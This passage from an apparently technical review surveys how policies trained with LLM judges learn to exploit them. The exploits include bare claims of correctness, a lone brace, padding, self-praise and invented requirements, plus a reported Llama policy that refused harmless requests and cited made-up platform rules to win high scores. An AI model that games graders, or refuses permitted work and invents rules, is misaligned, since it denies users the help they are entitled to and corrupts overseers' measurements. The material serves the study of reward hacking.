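Calibration may not have been the main reason for this success. The policy reached 75.5% with an ordinary judge built on the same 27B model, which is not significantly worse. The calibrated judge also did less well when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed. It gave an average reward of 0.28 although only 17% of the answers were correct, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 1.9 points. Even so, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10%.

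This judge was also about 15 times the size of the policy, so the gap view would predict a good result. But size alone can't explain the result, because three judges in Wang's study were also roughly 15 times the size of the 0.5B policy, and their plateaus were 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. The two studies used different problems and training settings, but those three judges graded the same policy under the same conditions.

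A smaller judge can also work if it has correct solutions to consult and is capable enough to use them. In *ExpRL* (2026), an 8B policy improved on every test after training with a 4B judge that had this access. On mathematics, the 4B judge misplaced 17.8% of scores with the correct solution and 39.2% without it. A 0.6B judge misplaced about 48% either way and gave unstable results.

### What the twelve pairs can and can't separate

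Before running most of the experiment, Wang chose two comparisons in which the views make different predictions. In both, the 0.5B policy's judge has the larger lead, but the 1.5B policy's judge is more accurate. A judge's lead is the log-odds of its AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy.

| Policy and Qwen2.5 judge | Judge's lead | AUC | Onset (step) | Plateau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
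| 0.5B with 3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 17.4 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B with 7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 44.8 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B with 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 14.0 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B with 3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 22.5 | 0.65 |

Exploitation started earlier and went further for the 0.5B policy in both comparisons. If the judge's lead over the policy were what mattered, it should have started later, or at least no earlier. Under the original definition of onset, which required $h$ to reach 0.5, exploitation began 3.5 times sooner with the 3B judge than with the 7B judge in the first two rows.

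Across all 12 pairs, the plateau had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Its correlation with the lead was −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. These estimates favor the judge view, but only weakly, because the interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. For the onset, neither correlation was clearly different from zero. All these intervals are probably too narrow, because the pairs share policies and judges.

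Adding more judges of the same policy wouldn't help tell the views apart. For any one policy, the lead is the log-odds of the AUC minus a constant, so the two measures rank the judges in the same order. Among the seven judges of the 0.5B policy, plateau has a correlation of −0.89 with both AUC and lead. Only comparisons between policies can separate the views, and Wang had two policies, with just five judges for the larger one.

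A judge's AUC also depends partly on the policy. All four judges that Wang paired with both policies were less accurate on the 1.5B policy's answers. For Llama 3.2 3B, the AUC fell from 0.762 to 0.697. The gap view predicts that stronger policies are harder to judge, and AUC, the measure that represents the judge view, already reflects some of that effect. The two views may therefore differ less than they seem to.

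One result favours the gap view. With the 7B judge, $h$ reached 0.5 after about 90 steps for the larger policy and 192 for the smaller one. Wang gives this little weight because 0.5 is just above the plateau for this judge, so small fluctuations determine when a run crosses it. At a threshold of 0.3, the onsets came at 45 and 49 steps, a difference well within the noise. With the 3B judge, exploitation at that threshold started later for the larger policy, contrary to the gap view's prediction.

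AUC doesn't fully explain the plateaus either. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2 3B had almost the same AUC on the 1.5B policy's answers (0.702 and 0.697), but their plateaus were 0.98 and 0.80. Qwen3-0.6B was the only judge smaller than its policy. Exploitation started at about the same step as with the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge (18 against 17), and both plateaus were close to the maximum, so there was no sign that being smaller made the judge easier to exploit. But Qwen3-0.6B wasn't much weaker than the policy, since it solved 58.5% of the problems itself and the policy solved 61%. None of the 12 pairs reproduces the situation that Kenton and colleagues studied, in which the policy became clearly better than its judge at solving the problems.

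## What happens in training on open-ended tasks?

A medical consultation or a short story has no answer key, so researchers who study open-ended training use a stronger judge as a reference, either a single large model or a panel. If the training judge's scores rise and the reference judge's don't, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. But the reference judge also has biases, and the comparison can't reveal any that the two judges share, because a trick that works on both raises both scores, just as better answers would.

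Wang and colleagues found signs of this in a policy trained with a judge that they had biased towards self-praise (the next section covers injected biases). On IFBench, which tests instructions with verifiable requirements, this policy scored 23.7, while a policy trained without the added bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better of two answers, the first policy scored 10.5 and the second scored 8.5.

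### Policies that fooled the gold judge

Liu and colleagues compared judges with and without a reasoning step. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers, which they used to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 judges. It later re-scored the trained policies on 1,000 held-out prompts. The policies started from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B.

The policies learned to exploit every judge without a reasoning step, across sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14B judge, and none prevented the exploitation.

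Training with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges looked much better. The policies again earned nearly the maximum from their own judge, but this time their gold scores kept rising too, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. (With a 1.7B reasoning judge, the gold scores still fell, though less severely.)

The outputs explain the late jump. By then, the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge was refusing harmless requests, such as one for an essay about good habits, and claiming that platform rules forbade them. After the refusal, it added a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, a passage praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule against exactly what the user had requested. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern consistently in the 100 or so outputs they inspected. In one example, the gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal a 9.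 Its instructions were already to give very low scores to answers written to manipulate the judge, and more specific warnings didn't help.

The same style worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 or DeepSeek-R1 achieved. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the policy won 39% of the time against o3-mini. The two Qwen policies did less well on Arena-Hard, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

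### Did reasoning make the judges better?

Liu and colleagues also varied how they built the judges. Agreement in this table is Krippendorff's alpha on a fixed test set, multiplied by 100. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it also accounts for how far apart two scores are.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
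| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, about 40 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | Fell most among the three reasoning lengths |
| 8B, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below the longest reasoning |
| 8B, about 980 tokens of reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning but no imitation of the gold judge | 86.0 | Failed to reach high levels |

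The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of all, but the policies exploited it anyway.

The last row may be the most informative. The standard reasoning judges were trained first to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, and then with reinforcement learning to match its scores. Without the imitation stage, the 4B judge's agreement fell only from 85.9 to 85.1, but policies trained with it or its 8B counterpart scored highly only with their own judge. Training with a Qwen3 4B judge that had reasoning turned on but no fine-tuning also produced little improvement in the gold scores.

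Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for training strong policies, but what those policies wrote also fits a less favourable explanation. By imitating the gold judge, the small judges may have learned its weaknesses along with its standards, so that the same tricks worked on both. Imitation can't directly explain the policies' success with GPT-4.1, which none of the judges had imitated. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses for that reason. It's also possible that reasoning judges resist simple tricks, so that a policy scores highly only after finding one that works on many judges.

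Pairwise judging didn't solve the problem. An answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat, which made training about six times slower. The policy again exploited a non-reasoning judge. When trained with an 8B reasoning judge, the Llama policy won 90.8% of the creative-writing comparisons and 86.2% of the technical ones, as judged by GPT-4.1, close to the results of OpenAI's o3. One of its tricks exploited the pairwise format by adding requirements that the user had never stated and that its own answer met, which made the other answer seem to fall short. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these additions as part of the request. Anand's high reliability ceiling for pairwise judging came from answers that no policy had optimised against the judge, so it doesn't show that pairwise judging stays reliable in training.

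### Exploiting a judge one criterion at a time

A rubric might seem harder to exploit, because the judge has to check many specific criteria instead of forming one overall impression. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show how this helps with random errors. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and each has a variance of $\tau^2$, the variance of the error in the final reward is

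$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

For five criteria with weights 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 64/16 = 4, so the rubric removes three quarters of the noise variance. But Bhattarai and colleagues point out that it does not reduce systematic errors. A judge that is too generous towards partial answers will probably be too generous on most of the criteria.

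Mahmoud and colleagues measured this kind of error in their medical and science runs, which used rubrics. On answers from the starting policy, the weaker of their two training judges, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with most of the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

Their measure, the exploitation rate, looks only at criteria that the training judge has just started to credit. Let $N_{ik}^{(t)}$ be 1 if the judge credits criterion $k$ on prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$ but did not credit it at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. Let $R_{ik}^{(t)}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject that criterion at checkpoint $t$. With rubric weights $w_{ik}$,

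$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}^{(t)}R_{ik}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}^{(t)}}$$

Suppose the judge newly credits two criteria, with weights of 3 and 2. All three panel members reject the first, but only two reject the second. Only the first counts as exploitation because the panel has to be unanimous, so the exploitation rate is 3/5, or 60%. This rule leaves out many doubtful cases.

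| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These runs used a policy with 7 billion parameters. In medicine with GPT-4o-mini, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to small policies. Each setting had only one run.

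The exploitation rate can rise without the judge making more mistakes. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong, the rate is 39%. If the policy then stops making real progress and earns only 60 new credits, of which 39 are wrong, the rate is 65%. A similar slowdown probably explains part of the increase in medicine. The policy improved at first, with the panel's score rising from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, but the score was 0.36 at step 450. The later rise in the policy's reward came mostly from credits that the panel would not have given.

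HealthBench gives a partly independent check, because doctors wrote its rubrics, although GPT-4.1 did the grading. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini went from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. So even the policy with the weak judge finished well above its starting point, and stopping early would have kept the rest of its gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign based on the policy's own probabilities, the self-internalization gap, which a later section covers.)

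To find out how the judges went wrong, they had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 incorrect credits, and sorted the explanations into three types:

- **Partial credit for compound criteria (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts an answer with only some of them, such as a treatment without the dose.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The answer never makes the required point, but the judge infers it from the context.
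- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer covers the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many incorrect credits as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as evidence of a general weakness in how language models check rubrics. However, they instructed GPT-5.4 to describe only the logical structure of each error, not its content. This would hide any differences in subject matter and may have made the errors look more alike than they were.

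### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly will reward bad answers if the rubric omits something important. With $J$ for the training judge's average score, $P$ for the panel's average score using the rubric and $q$ for true quality, the training judge's bias splits into two parts:

$$J - q = (J - P) + (P - q)$$

The first part is the training judge's error as measured by the panel, which the exploitation rate is meant to detect. The second part is whatever the rubric omits, plus any errors the panel makes.

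To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the starting model with the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b, using the same three panel models with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubric:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
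| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain why this happened. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, and only 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria for facts to mention and one for avoiding false claims, all with equal weight. A policy that adds three of the facts and one false claim gains 30% of the total score and loses at most 10%. The actual policy's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the other criteria, down slightly from 51.6%.

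The 78.4% figure probably overstates how much worse the answers became, because the instructions for judging without the rubric favored short answers. They listed conciseness and relevance among the qualities to rate, and told the judges to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The scale for factual correctness counted false claims, giving a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. An answer nearly three times as long would therefore score lower even if the same proportion of its claims were false. When a policy's answer to a given prompt met more of the criteria for including something, it also tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of them (−0.01). The policy may therefore not have become less accurate per claim, though extra false claims can still harm a patient.

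The overall rating still fell with a better judge, but by less. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

These results also limit what the HealthBench check can show. About 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also goes to criteria that reward including something, so a policy can raise its score by writing longer and more complete answers. When the panel compared answers to HealthBench questions without using a rubric, it rated the trained policy 0.24 points lower overall than the starting model, even though the trained policy's HealthBench score was higher.

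Adding a criterion against padding would help only if the judge could apply it. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, with response length as one of six criteria. The judge recognised 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. Its overall scores were also too high by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures come from one judge and a small test, but a policy that learns to write long answers would benefit from both errors.

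### Can the panel be fooled too?

The strong training judge in the rubric study, gpt-oss-120b, was also the gold judge for Liu and colleagues. Their policies learned to fool it without training directly on its scores, while Mahmoud and colleagues' policies trained on its verdicts at every step. If the policies in the rubric study had found a trick that also worked on the panel, the training judge's score and the panel's would have risen together and the exploitation rate would have stayed level. That pattern did occur with gpt-oss-120b, so the level rate can't by itself show whether a policy improved or learned to fool all four models.

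The refusal trick probably didn't recur in the rubric study, because a refusal doesn't list three symptoms or name a treatment and so would fail most of the criteria. The trained policy's answers became longer and more complete, and the panel models marked them down when grading without the rubric, which suggests that the panel could still detect at least some of the faults. The runs were also shorter, at no more than 475 steps, though the number of answers per step differed between the studies. A subtler shared error, such as accepting a confident but wrong medical claim, is harder to rule out.

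Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts, using about 3,200 verdicts on individual criteria in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies passes and failures.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
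| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |

By this measure, the panel members are hardly better than gpt-oss-120b. When all three reject something that gpt-oss-120b credited, the panel may be wrong, so some of the 15% to 28% exploitation rate in those runs could be false alarms. The panel members also agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of criteria when grading the starting policy's answers. That is a different measure on different answers, but it is consistent with all three making the same errors. The experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so we can't use the comparison to determine how accurate the panel was on the trained policies' answers.

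The findings about GPT-4o-mini are more reliable, because if the policy had partly fooled the panel, the panel would have rejected too few credits and the true exploitation rate would be even higher than measured. The result would be a false alarm only if the panel had become too strict on later answers.

Yang and colleagues faced the same question with their gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In their medical run without rubric dropout, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. They argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge can't explain the decline, because it would move the whole gold curve up or down without changing its shape.

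This argument works only if the bias is the same for every answer. If Claude always underrated long lists, its average score would fall as the policy wrote more of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this kind could produce the divergence, so they also examined the outputs. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit, so the decline was probably real.

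A policy can't raise its score on a test with an answer key by fooling a judge, but such tests don't measure how well it does open-ended tasks. Bhattarai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions from scientific and technical documents, with a judge that could see the source passage. The policy improved on four tests with answer keys: GSM8K, MATH and two versions of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These gains suggest that training with a rubric judge need not damage a model's reasoning, but a policy could get better at mathematics while writing worse consultations. They compared the trained policy with the starting model on these tests, not with a policy trained on random rewards, so the rubric may not have caused all of the improvement.

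### The goblins in ChatGPT

Developers rarely publish enough about a deployed model for readers to trace a strange habit back to its reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case, and explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but a larger one followed with GPT-5.4.

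The main clue was an optional "Nerdy" personality. It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which could explain part of this difference. OpenAI therefore compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

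Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion with it off as with it on. OpenAI then found many examples of both words in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the model use these words more often, developers reuse its outputs as training data, and the next model learns the habit from them.

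OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress these mentions.

OpenAI calls the source a "reward signal" and doesn't specify whether it was a prompted judge or a reward model, so this isn't a confirmed case of a policy exploiting an AI judge. Creature metaphors are also arguably a reasonable way to sound playful. Still, the case shows that a small preference in a reward used for one narrow purpose can affect a model's answers elsewhere and reach later models through their training data. Users and employees noticed this habit because the word was unusual. They might have taken much longer to notice a general increase in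 length or confidence.

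## Which of a judge's blind spots will a policy find, and when?

A policy doesn't always exploit the judge that does worst in tests. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with known answers. A program compared each answer with the key, and a small language model rechecked the answers that the program rejected. For this second judge, they tried both DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a version of it that they had fine-tuned for the task. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the judge accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%.

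The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge, which was the more accurate one. At around step 450, the policy's reward rose sharply, and the scores from GPT-4o, the gold judge, later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. It did nothing similar when the original model was the judge, although that model accepted 24% of empty symbols and 21% of gibberish in a separate test. The fine-tuned judge accepted 30% of empty symbols and 11% of gibberish, so it was better at rejecting gibberish.

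Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to exploit the original model. But writing a single brace takes no skill, and the same policy wrote one with the other judge. A better explanation has to include how often the policy writes answers like that in the first place.

### Exposure

GRPO amplifies whatever the judge accepts, as Gupta and Joshi point out, but it can only amplify answers that the policy writes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin combine these two conditions in one number. Suppose that a pattern makes up a share $p$ of the policy's answers (its propensity), and the judge wrongly accepts it at a rate FPR. With $N$ answers per training step, the pattern's exposure is

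$$N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

which is the number of rewarded answers of this kind to expect in each step at the start of training.

Each training step had 32 prompts with eight answers each, or 256 answers. In 2.13% of its answers, one starting policy only claimed to have analysed the problem and found the answer correct. The judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems, so its exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3. In another 0.59% of answers, the policy announced a proof but never gave one. The judge accepted this 90% of the time, for an exposure of 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4. The policy exploited the bare claim first, as the exposures predicted. A test of the judge alone would have ranked the missing proof as the bigger risk.

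The false positive rate (FPR) has to be measured on the exact string the policy writes, because similar strings can have very different rates. Huang and colleagues' two judges accepted empty symbols at similar rates on average, but Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" 63% of the time and the original 13%. They then used both judges to train the same starting policies on hard problems. The policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one, the run where its peak exposure was largest.

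Exposure could therefore explain the puzzle, but nobody measured how often the policy in the original experiment wrote these strings. The judges' instructions also differed, since only the fine-tuned judge's included the question. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question made some judges much less likely to accept empty answers, so the difference may come partly from the instructions rather than the fine-tuning.

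### Planting the patterns

Only 19 of 174,760 answers from Lyu and colleagues' untrained policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, matched any of the 14 patterns they were studying. Total exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted every such answer. They could not wait for exploitation to arise naturally, so they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with examples of the patterns.

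The experiment used three versions of the policy. Each pattern replaced 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third, so its frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it. Together, the patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than a developer would expect to find by accident.

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps and used seven judges, all with access to the correct answers. Four judges graded all three versions of the policy during training on both hard and easy problems (24 runs), and the other three graded them on hard problems only (nine runs). The last three runs used policies without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers showing it rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

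In all 12 runs where the policy exploited the judge, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest FPR in six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it had neither.

FPR alone predicted which patterns the policies would exploit at all nearly as well as exposure did, with an AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.974 across the 24 runs with the four main judges. This is probably because many patterns had an FPR near zero, which rules them out whatever the policy does. Knowing the policy's habits helps more in predicting which of the remaining patterns it will exploit first.

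The 12 runs started from only three policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Lyu and colleagues also did ten other runs, recording their predictions before training. Six of these used new starting policies with two planted patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose each pair of patterns so that exposure disagreed with either FPR or propensity. The rates below come from the first of two runs per pair.

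| Pair and pattern | Propensity | FPR | Exposure | Exploited at step (run 1, run 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: bare claim of correctness | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | 60, 50 |
| 1: proof announced but not given | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | never, 70 |
| 2: "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | 40, 40 |
| 2: "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | 50, 170 |
| 3: proof announced but not given | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | 60, 50 |
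| 3: fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | never, never |

Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern the policy exploited in all six runs. In the other four runs, a rule rejected one pattern, as if the developer had fixed that loophole. Exposure predicted correctly in three of these, and FPR alone in none. In two of the four, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first, and the policy began exploiting another pattern just 10 and 20 steps later than before. Fixing one loophole may therefore gain a developer very little time.

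### Timing and takeovers

If a policy needs about $K$ rewarded examples before a pattern takes off, and it collects $E$ of them per step, the pattern takes off after about $K/E$ steps. Doubling the exposure then halves the waiting time. The first exploits in the 12 main runs fit this well. Lyu and colleagues' fitted curve is

$$t \approx \frac{281}{E^{1.03}}$$

which gives about 140 steps for an exposure of 2 and 70 for an exposure of 4. One plausible reason is that each rewarded example multiplies the pattern's probability by a similar factor, so the number of examples needed depends only weakly on how common the pattern was at the start. The number still varied, from 234 to 804. The predictions recorded in advance also had wide margins. For the first run in the table, the predicted step was 82, with a window from 44 to 153.

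In the main runs, the policy didn't exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92, but 1.92 isn't a safe level, because the runs were short. For an exposure of 0.5, the curve puts the start of exploitation at about 575 steps, well after these runs ended.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) also suggests that a policy can learn to exploit rare patterns, but takes longer to do so. The company, which offers tools for reinforcement learning, rewarded a 1-billion-parameter model for using an arbitrary word in stories about a forest. "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of stories before training and 48% after 100 steps. Under the one-over-exposure rule, a word that starts out five times as common should take a fifth as long to spread. But "forgotten" started at 7.81% and reached half of all stories in 11 steps, while "midnight" started at 1.56% and took 18. The rule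 may therefore be specific to the set-up in which Lyu and colleagues found it.

Exposure at the start also doesn't predict which pattern will dominate at the end. In GRPO, a pattern becomes more common when the judge accepts it more often than the average answer in its group. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this process to natural selection. At first, the judge for the first pair in the table accepted about 21% of all answers, so both the bare claim (accepted 61% of the time) and the missing proof (90%) could spread. Once the bare claim filled most groups, the average acceptance rate approached 61%, and of the two, only the missing proof still had an advantage.

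In the second run of that pair, the missing proof passed the threshold at step 70 and had replaced the bare claim by step 300. In the first run, the policy had stopped writing missing proofs by then, so the bare claim remained. Across all the experiments, six runs had a later exploit, and in each of them it had a higher FPR than the first. So exposure is the better guide to which exploit a policy finds first, and FPR is the better guide to which exploit could replace it, as long as the policy still writes answers of that kind.

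### Hard prompts

In the main experiment, the policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. It had solved the easy ones five to seven times. Across the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their problems, the policy exploited the judge in 7 of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. The judges were equally lenient on both sets, accepting 14.7% of the planted patterns in each.

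The difference comes from how GRPO compares answers. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers in a group, with a reward of 1 for each accepted answer and 0 for the rest. The mean reward is $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so each accepted answer has an advantage of

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

If the judge accepts just one answer in eight, $q = 1/8$ and the advantage is $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$. If it accepts seven, each one's advantage is $\sqrt{1/7} \approx 0.38$. A "{" that is the only accepted answer in its group therefore gets seven times as much reinforcement as one accepted alongside six correct solutions. (Lyu and colleagues divide by the sample standard deviation, which lowers these figures to 2.47 and 0.35 but leaves the ratio the same.)

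Actual groups were less extreme. Early in training, the three judges with exploitable flaws accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. On average, the advantage of an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. It would still be more than twice as large without dividing by the standard deviation, so the division explains little of the gap.

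Rejected exploits matter too, because they have a negative advantage. Averaged over accepted and rejected answers, a pattern's advantage is proportional to FPR − $q$. A pattern with an FPR of 61% does much better than the average answer on hard problems, but no better on easy ones, where the judge accepts ordinary answers just as often. Adding this correction to the exposure score raised its AUC from 0.974 to 0.993. It also explains the one failed prediction, where the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, only slightly more often than it accepted ordinary answers (26%).

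The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. The result doesn't hold for every kind of exploit. Prime Intellect also rewarded its model for using the word "silver" in short texts that had to meet other requirements. In two runs, the requirements were so easy that the model met them from the start, and it took 47 and 51 steps for half of its texts to contain the word. When the model could improve gradually at the main task, this took 58 and 77 steps. It was fastest, at 38 steps, when the requirements were almost impossible to meet.

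These results differ because the exploits earn their reward in different ways. A "{" replaces a solution, and a correct solution already gets the full reward, so the exploit adds little on easy problems. The word "silver" earned a bonus on top of the main task score. When every text had full marks for the task, the bonus was the only difference left for training to reinforce. A judge's preference for self-praise or a confident tone probably works more like a bonus, so easy prompts may not protect against it.

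### Planting a bias in the judge

Wang and colleagues studied bonuses of this kind by adding known biases to a judge. Their reward came from two copies of the same 27-billion-parameter model. The first scored each answer against a rubric. The second only checked for one planted feature, such as self-praise, and returned $b = 1$ if it was present and $b = 0$ if not. The policy's reward was

$$J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

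Since the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the policy began to collect the bonus without improving its answers.

They tested four features: certain words, a friendly tone (such as a warm closing phrase), self-praise and a fixed three-part format. Each was planted in two runs of a 4-billion-parameter policy, one on instruction following and one on medical questions. They dated the onset of exploitation to the step at which both the average bonus and the feature's share of top-scoring answers passed a threshold. (The next section covers an agent that they built to find this step from training logs.)

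The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, but the onset varied from step 68 to step 478:

| Task | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical questions | Friendly tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
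| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures whether a feature tends to occur in successful answers, meaning those with a clean score above 0.5. If 20% of successful answers and 32% of the others contain self-praise, the odds ratio is (0.20/0.80)/(0.32/0.68) = 0.53. A value of 1 means no association. Wang and colleagues calculated it over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation.

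They call the time a policy takes to start exploiting a bias the bias's discoverability, and conclude that policies discover a bias sooner when the feature the judge favors tends to appear in answers that are actually good. Ordinary training then makes the feature more common as it makes good answers more common. When the feature tends to appear in bad answers, training pushes the policy away from it.

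The two self-praise runs fit this explanation well, but the rest of the evidence is weaker. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. One rewarded certain words on medical questions, and the other rewarded the format on instruction following. At all three bonus sizes, including the original, the policy exploited the words at least 180 steps sooner than the format, so under this explanation the words should have had the higher odds ratio. They did in only one of six comparisons, which used the first 30 and the first 60 steps at each bonus size.

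They treat what happens after onset separately, as exploitability. In five of the six runs, the planted feature spread to at least another 40% of answers within 100 steps. The three-part format spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made almost no difference to the rate of spread.

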